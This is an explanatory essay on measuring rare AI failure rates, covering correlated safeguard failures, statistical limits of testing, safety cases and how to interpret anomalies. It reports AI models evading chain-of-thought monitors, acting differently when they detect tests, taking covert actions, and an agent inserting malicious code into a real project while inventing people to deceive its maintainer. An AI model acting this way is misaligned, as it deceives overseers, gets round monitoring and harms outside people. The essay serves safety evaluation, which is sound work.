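Suppose a system has three layers of safeguards, and each misses one attack in 100. If they fail independently, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A developer who couldn't build a single safeguard with that failure rate might well be able to build three that each miss one attack in 100.

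But the layers may not fail independently. Three smoke detectors on one electrical circuit all stop working when the fuse blows. When several safeguards fail for one shared reason, it is called a common-cause failure. Suppose each layer has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and 5 per cent of its failures come from a cause that disables all three. The chance of a common-cause failure is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. The chance that all three fail separately is still less than one in a million, which adds almost nothing to the total. The system is about 500 times more likely to fail than it seemed.

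Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would disable that layer too. Making the layers less alike would help more. If only 1 per cent of failures had a shared cause, the combined miss rate would fall to about 1 in 10,000.

AI safeguards can easily fail for the same reason. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of bad intent. Financial Express reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, Astra completed simulated attacks without writing any reasoning. Two monitors that both rely on the chain of thought would both miss such an attack. OpenAI is looking into alternatives, including monitors that examine activity inside the network.

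The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. No single failure may be catastrophic, and designers must assume that each one will happen, however improbable it seems. The FAA allows rare exceptions, for instance when a supposed failure is physically very implausible. Under such a rule, an AI developer with three monitors would have to plan for all three to fail together until it had shown that they fail independently.

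This rule may suit AI better than a numerical limit. The FAA regards its numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement and says meeting them may not be sufficient. Such numbers would be much harder to establish for AI, but a developer can ask today what would happen if its best safeguard stopped working.

### Many copies of one model

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which greatly increases the total hours in which a failure could occur. If 100,000 copies of an agent ran day and night, they would together run for about 877 million hours a year. If each copy had a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of causing an irretrievable failure, and the copies failed independently, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 58 per cent, even though each copy would meet the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

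Copies of one model probably won't fail independently, because they have the same weights and so the same faults. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one fails that day, but practically no chance that half of them do. If they fail only when a rare event triggers the same fault in every copy, the chance of any failure that day is just 1 in 1,000, but all 1,000 copies would fail together.

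Whether independent failures or shared faults are more dangerous depends on how many agents it takes to cause a disaster, as in Carlsmith's table of strategic advantages. Independent failures are worse if one agent is enough, because any of the many agents could be the one that fails, while shared faults are worse if many agents must fail at once. Real copies fall somewhere between failing independently and failing together, since each gets different instructions and a different task. The break-in at Hugging Face involved more than 1,000 agents, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, so many copies can misbehave in a single incident.

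A developer might also use one copy of a model to supervise another. If one copy can't recognise a certain kind of attack as wrong, the other may well miss it too.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some technologies no amount of care would prevent a serious accident forever. He developed this view after Three Mile Island, where several small faults and mistakes combined in a way that nobody had foreseen. Two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, for example, which left the operators more confused than before. In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that such accidents are a normal result of two features of a system:

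- Complex interactions, in which parts affect each other in ways that operators don't expect and can't easily see.
- Tight coupling, in which trouble in one part quickly spreads to others, leaving little time to step in.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a professor falls ill, someone else can teach the class. A railway is tightly coupled, but its parts mostly interact in simple, predictable ways. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Small faults are common, and each may be harmless on its own, but if the plant runs long enough, some of them will combine into an accident.

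Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) apply this argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*. Neural networks are complex in Perrow's sense, because nobody can trace how they will respond to a new input. Few systems connected several models when Bianchi and colleagues were writing, so coupling was still loose. They did not expect fatal accidents soon, but they expected coupling to tighten. That prediction now looks sound, because agents have since begun to hand tasks to other agents and act without waiting for a person. Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening the coupling where possible, for instance by having a person confirm an important action before a system carries it out.

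Perrow's argument applies even if no AI has bad goals. An agent could delete a file that it wrongly believes to be a duplicate, a second agent could restore an outdated version, and a third could act on that version before anyone noticed. Extra safeguards don't always help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest, as the gauges did.

Some organisations run dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes what they tend to have in common. They put safety first, keep backups, train constantly in simulations, and let the people closest to a problem make decisions. They also limit how much they learn by trial and error, so their record is encouraging for anyone who has to avoid a first failure. However, their staff practise on equipment that changes little from year to year,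 whereas AI developers replace their models every few months.

Williams and Yampolskiy also discuss an attempt to reconcile the two views. Perrow may be right that an accident will happen eventually, but this hardly matters if it would take far longer than anyone will use the system. With a constant risk of one in a million per year, the chance of an accident would take almost 700,000 years to reach 50 per cent. At one in 100 per year, it would take 69 years. So even if accidents are inevitable in Perrow's sense, someone still has to estimate how often they happen.

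### Tolerable risk and the cost of delay

No powerful technology can be perfectly safe, and waiting for a safer one can also do harm. A commenter in a discussion of AGI compares excessive caution with banning nuclear power stations because of a small risk of disaster and continuing to burn fossil fuels instead. The commenter also thinks AGI might protect humanity from other dangers, such as asteroids and pandemics. Someone replies that the asteroid risk is tiny compared with the risk from a misaligned AGI.

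Safety regulators already accept some risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards some risks as unacceptable whatever the usual benefits, and others as too small to worry about. It calls the risks in between tolerable, meaning that people may take them for a benefit if they first reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. As a rough upper limit for tolerable risks, it suggests a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, who usually have less choice about the risk.

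Applying the second figure directly to extinction would be a mistake. If some technology gave each of eight billion people a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, about 800,000 would die annually and the survivors could demand changes. If it instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone together, each person's risk would be the same, but no one would survive to change anything. Over a century, that annual risk would amount to about a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

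The same calculation can include the harm from delay. About 60 million people die every year. If a safe and very capable AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, which is a generous assumption, delaying it by a year would lead to six million more deaths. That is 0.075 per cent of the world's eight billion people, so even someone who cares only about people alive today should accept the delay if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who also cares about future generations should accept it for a smaller reduction.

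A year of waiting achieves this only if people use it to make the AI safer. If a careful developer stops and a careless one overtakes it, the delay could lead to deaths without reducing the chance of extinction.

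## What tests can show about rare failures

Once a developer has decided how low a failure rate it needs, it has to find out whether its system achieves that rate. The obvious way is to run the system many times and count the failures. If there are none, failures are probably rare, but the number of runs limits how low a rate the test can show.

### The rule of three

If a system gets through n independent trials without failing, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. They call this the rule of three. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance equals 0.05, since a clean result would be even less likely at any higher rate. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), so at the bound pn is about ln 20, which is almost exactly 3.

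After 3,000 clean runs, a developer can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If customers then used the agent a million times a day, it could still fail almost 1,000 times a day.

Tests like this can't realistically support aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, because that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. An AI developer could run 100,000 copies at once and finish in about three and a half years, but developers replace their models every few months, and a new model needs new trials. Copies that get similar tasks also repeat each other's work, so there may be far fewer independent trials than runs.

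A clean record is also weak evidence about a future much longer than the record. If an engineer starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely, and a system then runs for t years without failing, she should give it a t/(t + s) chance of getting through another s years. After one clean year, she should give it an even chance of surviving the next year but only about a 9 per cent chance of surviving the next ten. She would need 990 clean years to be 99 per cent confident about ten more. An engineer can be more confident if she already has good reason, independent of the test, to expect a low failure rate.

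### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Aircraft makers faced this problem when they began to let computers control flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method could establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. Ordinary testing would take far too long, and they found that two apparent shortcuts don't help.

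One shortcut is a reliability growth model. Engineers record how long a program runs between failures while they find and fix its bugs, then extrapolate the trend. If the gaps have grown from one hour to ten and then to a hundred, the next might be a thousand. But to follow the trend anywhere near a billion hours, engineers would have to wait through enormous gaps between failures, and any repair can introduce a new bug.

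The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the majority decide when the versions disagree. If the versions fail independently, engineers can test each one to a modest standard and multiply the failure rates, as they might with layers of protection. But they also need evidence that the failures are independent. Showing by testing that two versions fail together less than once in a billion hours would take as long as showing that a single program fails that rarely.

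In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini considered a wider range of evidence in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, including mathematical models of a system's structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence, but not enough. In their view, nobody had a way to validate such high reliability in a system that relies on complex software. In their 2011 paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they recall that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the earlier paper.

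A program may well fail less than once in a billion hours, even though nobody can show this beforehand by testing. Airlines can put such a program into service and build up evidence over millions of flights, but developers can't safely do this with an AI system that might cause a failure nobody could recover from.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

AI researchers have found ways to get more information from each trial. A language model's answers are partly random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times may comply the next time. A tester who tries each request once sees only refusals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability that each request produces the bad behaviour, called its elicitation probability. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small sample of requests to forecast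 the highest in a much larger sample.

For example, suppose the worst request in a typical batch of 100 succeeds one time in a million (10^6), and the worst in a typical batch of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000 (10^4). The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it falls by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in requests, so the worst of 10,000 should succeed about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of requests. They justify the line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

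They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Across all their tests of the single worst request, the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

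Jones and colleagues also gave a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and varied the instructions that told it what kind of assistant to be. Their forecasts of how likely the model was to choose the bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. However, a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

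A company deciding whether to improve a chatbot's filters can often accept a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten. An error that large is less acceptable when the failure could not be undone, and about one in seven misuse forecasts was off by even more. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test sample, whereas companies handle billions of requests a day.

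*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to make rare failures easier to find. This means sampling from a distribution where the rare event is common and then correcting for the change. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, then sample from that. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers.

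In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare events happen by working in stages. To estimate how often a model produces an absurdly long answer, a researcher could keep the prompts that gave the longest tenth of answers, search similar prompts for still longer answers, and repeat. If she does this three times and a fifth of the final prompts give an absurdly long answer, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The team needed as few as 200 trials for an estimate. But they generated their prompts artificially, and they warn that the results don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

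The staged method works for long answers because length increases gradually, so the search can move from a fairly long answer to a longer one. An agent's attempt to seize power might have no such intermediate steps if the agent behaves perfectly until it has a good chance of success. Importance sampling has a similar weakness, since researchers can't correctly estimate how often a kind of harm occurs if their unsafe version of the model hardly ever produces it.

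### When deployment differs from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that customers may find new uses for it. The rule of three depends on the same assumption, so if an agent completes 3,000 ten-minute tasks without trouble, its developer has learned little about how it will behave over a week.

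OpenAI encountered this problem in 2026 with a model that worked on long tasks. After several incidents in internal use, the company paused the deployment and built new tests from the failures it had observed. It found that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model safer in use.

Developers can make their tests longer and more varied, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that nobody can test a model in every possible environment. For example, developers cannot test a model by giving it a real chance to overpower humanity.

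### Models that recognise tests

A more realistic test helps only if the model can't tell that it is a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on training meant to reduce covert actions, such as lying or deliberately underperforming. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that, across more than 180 test environments, the training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

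However, the models often speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and the training made them do so more openly. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks and rarer when they added them. Some of the roughly thirtyfold improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they suspected a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges this possibility.

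Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026 the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases but only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones. Yet they respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

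The explanation may be that many models misunderstood the test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The comparison with real use is rough because the researchers could only approximately match test cases to real ones. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. A developer can therefore use such a test to compare models, but the score doesn't give a model's real failure rate.

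A scheming model would be more dangerous, because it would behave better in tests than in use. If it always recognised tests, it could pass three million as easily as 3,000. The rule of three would then give a much smaller upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit would apply only to the model's behaviour when it detected a test.

Researchers mostly judge whether a model has recognised a test by reading its written reasoning, so they can miss a model that recognises the test without mentioning it. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report raises the possibility that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. More capable models are also better at spotting artificial details, so newer models may recognise tests that earlier ones did not.

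### When the calculation itself may be wrong

When testing isn't enough, people often calculate a risk from theory instead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory could be false, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made a mistake in the sums. If X is the disaster and A is the event that the argument is sound, the full probability is

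P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose engineers calculate that a disaster has a 1 in a billion chance. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and if it is, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The possibility of a flawed argument therefore adds a risk of 1 in a million, which makes the total risk about 1,000 times what they calculated. Making the calculated figure smaller would hardly change the total.

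Ord and colleagues' test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^(−40). If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster in that case, the total would be about 10^(−10). Both chances are invented and may be much too high. But to believe the total was near 10^(−40), someone would have to be almost perfectly certain that the physicists had made no relevant mistake.

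Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons. It yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

Even if the argument that a disaster is improbable is flawed, the risk may still be tiny, so not every improbable disaster deserves serious worry. A second argument that relies on different assumptions also helps. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, in collisions more energetic than the collider's, without destroying them. We have no comparable natural record of people surviving superintelligences.

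The same formula applies to the earlier example of three safeguards. Together they miss one attack in a million if they fail independently, but about one in 2,000 if a few of their failures share a cause. A developer who is 90 per cent sure that the failures are independent, and otherwise expects the higher rate, should put the risk at about one in 20,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 10 per cent chance that the failures are not independent.

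Arguments that AI will probably kill everyone can be flawed too, so someone who finds one convincing should still lower the probability somewhat. But a possible flaw can make a calculated risk of one in a billion thousands of times too low, whereas allowing for a 10 per cent chance of a flaw can't lower a calculated risk of 90 per cent below 81 per cent.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the idea to other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

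A developer might claim that a training run can't cause serious harm outside the company. It could support this with three narrower claims: that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors will notice if it tries, and that staff can stop the run in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a record of attempts to break out of the sandbox. A critic can then ask whether one fault in the company's network would disable both the sandbox and the monitors. Such an argument relies less on the model's good behaviour, which is the hardest part to test.

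On 28 September 2026, two months after disclosing its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed that developers of the most capable models be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and keep records that nobody can alter. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

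OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new capabilities bring unexpected complexity. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had made safety cases part of its process by November. It had also come to believe that the most capable models should train without live internet access. Without that access, a model has fewer ways to do harm, regardless of how it behaves in tests.

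A safety case still depends on its evidence. Apollo Research, one of four outside organisations that OpenAI has engaged to complement its safety cases, will examine four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not make it do so.
- Models have not attempted this during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

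The claim about tests is weaker if the model recognises the tests. The claim about internal use, like any clean record, means little unless the monitors would have caught an attempt. The argument therefore depends heavily on the last claim, but OpenAI has already seen Astra complete simulated attacks without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

Outside assessors may find flaws that the developer missed, which reduces the chance that the whole argument is unsound. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions. It can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access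 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

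## When an anomaly is a fluke and when it is evidence

Suppose an agent escapes from its sandbox once in 1,000 test runs, and nothing unusual happens when the developer repeats that run. Whether the developer can safely ignore the escape depends on what caused it.

### Three explanations of an odd result

Suppose a machine fills flour bags to one kilogram, and an inspector finds a bag that weighs 900 grams. There are three likely explanations:

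- A measurement fault: the bag is full, but the scale is wrong.
- A rare outcome of a stable process: the machine's output varies a little, and about one bag in 10,000 comes out this light.
- A systematic fault: a valve sticks whenever the flour is damp.

An agent's escape could have the same kinds of cause. The log may record an escape that never happened. The agent's choices are partly random, so it may choose a harmful action in a small fraction of runs. Or something specific, such as a task it can't complete by permitted means, may reliably lead it to look for a way out.

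The central mistake in dismissing anomalies is using the word "fluke" for rare outcomes as well as for measurement faults. If one bag in 10,000 is light, a factory that fills a million bags should expect about 100 light ones. After a rare failure the next run will probably be fine, but an engineer who calls the failure a fluke is wrong if she expects the next million runs to all be fine too.

Some anomalies are flukes. If a technician set off the escape alarm while testing it, the alarm is not evidence about the agent. But a cause that looks like a one-off may recur. If a tester accidentally gave the agent a password, that tester may never do it again, but another tester or a customer might.

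A rare outcome can come from a systematic fault that only unusual conditions trigger. An agent that escapes once in 1,000 runs might have a small chance of escaping on any given task, or it might always escape when given one unusual kind of task. In the second case, a customer who gave it only that kind of task would see it escape on every run.

### One escape in 1,000 runs

If an agent escapes once in 1,000 runs, the best single estimate of its escape rate is 1 in 1,000, but many other rates also fit the result. Statisticians usually give a 95 per cent interval, which leaves out the rates that would make the result very surprising. If p is the chance of an escape per run, and the runs are independent, they find the two ends of the interval as follows:

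- At the lower end, there is only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one or more escapes. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^1000 = 0.025 gives a rate of about 1 in 40,000.
- At the upper end, there is only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one escape or none. Solving (1 − p)^1000 + 1000p(1 − p)^999 = 0.025 gives a rate of about 1 in 180.

If customers then run the agent a million times a day under similar conditions, it will escape between 25 and 5,600 times a day. Even the lower figure amounts to more than 9,000 escapes a year.

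Repeating the run a few times hardly helps. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, ten more runs have a 99 per cent chance of all being clean. Another 1,000 clean runs would only halve both ends of the interval, to about 13 and 2,800 escapes a day.

### Possibility and frequency

A single event is weak evidence about how often something happens, but it can be strong evidence that it is possible. This follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the new evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

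Suppose a developer thinks that escape rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely, and then sees exactly one escape in 1,000 runs. The chance of that result is 37 per cent at the higher rate and 9 per cent at the lower one, a likelihood ratio of about 4. She should now be 80 per cent confident in the higher rate, with a 20 per cent chance remaining that the true rate is ten times lower.

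Now suppose she was 99 per cent sure that the agent could never escape, and thought there was a 1 per cent chance that it escapes about once in 1,000 runs. If it can escape, there is a 63 per cent chance that it does so at least once in the test. If it can't, the log will show an escape only by mistake, and the chance of that might be 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio for a logged escape is therefore about 630, which raises the probability that the agent can escape from 1 per cent to about 86 per cent.

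This conclusion depends on the log being reliable. If the chance of a mistaken entry were 1 in 10, the same entry would raise the probability only to about 6 per cent. The developer should therefore check first whether the escape happened. If it did, any safety case that claims the agent can't leave its sandbox is wrong, however rare escapes are.

### What tells the explanations apart

Three kinds of evidence help to separate a measurement fault, a rare outcome and a systematic fault:

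- Repetition: a rare outcome comes back at roughly the same rate in a large enough sample, and a systematic fault comes back whenever its conditions do. A measurement fault can come back too, so it is best to repeat the measurement with a different instrument.
- A mechanism: someone finds a cause that could produce the anomaly, and ideally shows that the anomaly disappears when they remove the cause.
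- A further prediction that can fail: if an explanation is correct, something else should also be true, and someone can check whether it is.

"It was probably a glitch" offers no mechanism and makes no prediction, so no later observation could count against it.

### The neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011 physicists reported that neutrinos, tiny particles that pass easily through rock, seemed to travel faster than light. They travelled 730 kilometres from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to the OPERA detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. The physicist Matt Strassler explains that they arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, the physicists had recorded more than 15,000 neutrinos and spent months looking for an error.

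With so many neutrinos recorded, random variation was unlikely to explain the result, but a measurement fault plausibly could. Relativity had survived many tests, so suppose there was a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that neutrinos really travel this fast. Suppose also that there was a 1 in 100 chance that such a complicated experiment had a hidden timing fault of the right size. The fault would then be 10,000 times more probable. Recording more neutrinos with the same clock wouldn't change this, because the fault would affect every measurement.

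In November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos. About 20 arrived, and they were still early. This ruled out an error in the neutrinos' departure time, but the team still relied on the same clock at Gran Sasso.

Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, had also predicted that neutrinos travelling faster than light would lose energy on the way by emitting pairs of electrons and positrons. Almost none should therefore have arrived with energies above about 12.5 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). But the neutrinos that OPERA detected averaged 17.5 GeV and ranged up to 50 GeV, as *A Resolution to Cherenkov-like Radiation of OPERA Neutrinos* (2011) points out. *Constraints on Neutrino Velocities Revisited* (2011) independently confirmed the calculation.

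The OPERA team then found the cause, which it describes in the revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011). A badly connected optical cable had delayed the signal to the detector's main clock by 73 nanoseconds, so the clock ran behind and made the neutrinos seem to arrive early. A second fault, in the clock's oscillator, partly offset the error. When engineers reconnected the cable, the delay returned to its 2006 value.

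To find out when the cable had come loose, the team used muons, particles from cosmic rays that passed through OPERA and then through another detector 160 metres away. The time difference between the two detectors had jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, so the fault had affected all the neutrino data. After the corrections, the neutrinos' speed was consistent with that of light.

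In March 2012 ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso, reported seven neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. It had its own timing system, so its seven neutrinos were better evidence than OPERA's 15,000. The physicists were right to doubt the original result, but they found the loose cable only because they kept looking for an explanation.

### The low ozone readings

In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning dramatically every spring. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Bhartia and McPeters (2018) reject the popular story that NASA's satellite had recorded this earlier but nobody at NASA noticed because its software threw the low readings away as errors. They worked on the satellite data at NASA and say the team noticed the readings within hours.

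The software estimated ozone by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard atmospheric profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units of ozone. It couldn't reliably process readings far outside this range, so it flagged them. *What did NASA know?* (Gavin Schmidt, 2017) puts the lower cut-off at 180 units.

When the team processed the October 1983 data in June 1984, it found an unusually large number of flagged readings over Antarctica. The team first suspected the instrument, because the satellite was well past its design lifetime, but soon ruled this out. It then compared the readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which were about twice as high and looked normal.

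The ground station's data were wrong because its staff had read the wrong channels on their instrument, Schmidt reports, and they later withdrew the data. The team became confident in the satellite only when the station's readings for October 1984 agreed with the satellite's. In December 1984 the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference, five months before the British paper appeared.

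In an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, Joe Farman, who led the British work, says that NASA's software was flagging about 70 per cent of the October data and nobody was looking. The conference summary is good evidence that somebody was looking. Even so, satellites had occasionally recorded very low ozone over Antarctica since 1970, and scientists hadn't established whether those readings were real.

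In this case the misleading measurement was the one that looked normal. An engineer who checks only surprising readings will miss faults of this kind, and may then use the faulty readings to dismiss a correct one.

Repetition showed that the low ozone was systematic. Satellites confirmed that it returned every spring over a large region, according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. Scientists still disagreed about the cause, with some blaming chlorine from industrial chemicals and others suggesting the solar cycle or rising air that contained little ozone. Research flights in 1987 showed that chlorine was responsible. Schmidt thinks the delay of several months in recognising the problem made little difference to the treaty that followed, but the same delay might be too long in a faster-moving failure.

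### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026 UK AISI gave seven AI models a cybersecurity exercise with access to the real internet and switched off their usual cyber safeguards. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5, which Anthropic makes available only to selected organisations, tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. It invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

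Most of the 19 actions belonged to one agent's long campaign, so it makes more sense to count runs than actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the rate would be about 10 to 36 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs, which gives an interval from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 7. The other five models had no such cases, but they averaged only about nine runs each. Even a model that took unsanctioned actions in 28 per cent of its runs would have a 5 per cent chance of taking none in nine runs.

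The real uncertainty is greater, because the runs were not fully independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI also says it can't tell how likely the behaviour is outside such tests. But it concludes that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and a few runs are enough to support that.

A measurement fault can't explain the incident, since the maintainer received the malicious code and GitHub, the site that hosted the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules. A one-off mistake in the setup is more plausible, but it would explain only some of the misbehavior. In some runs, AISI had accidentally given the agents instructions that made the exercise look impossible to complete within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the information they needed.

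The behaviour also recurred in later experiments. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the original run, the model began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for AISI in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 (another Anthropic model) in 8 per cent and Sol in 7 per cent.

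Mythos 5 might have made an honest mistake, since it had written that the maintainer was a simulated person. If so, it should have stopped once it had good evidence that he was real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by adding such evidence to the model's summary of its earlier work and letting it continue in a simulation. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. But even after 16, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

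These results are strong evidence against an honest mistake, but they aren't conclusive. The replays were simulated and the model may sometimes have noticed, though Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that this changes their main findings.

The researchers suggest a mechanism they call motivated reasoning, in which the model looks for reasons why its plan for finishing the task is acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that he was simulated. They suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but lacked the information about training to confirm this. Their explanation is therefore much less certain than OPERA's loose cable, which engineers could reconnect to see whether the delay disappeared.

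### When the anomaly does not come back

AI models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, so a clean test result after a repair is weaker evidence that the repair worked than it would be for a simple machine, such as one that fills flour bags.

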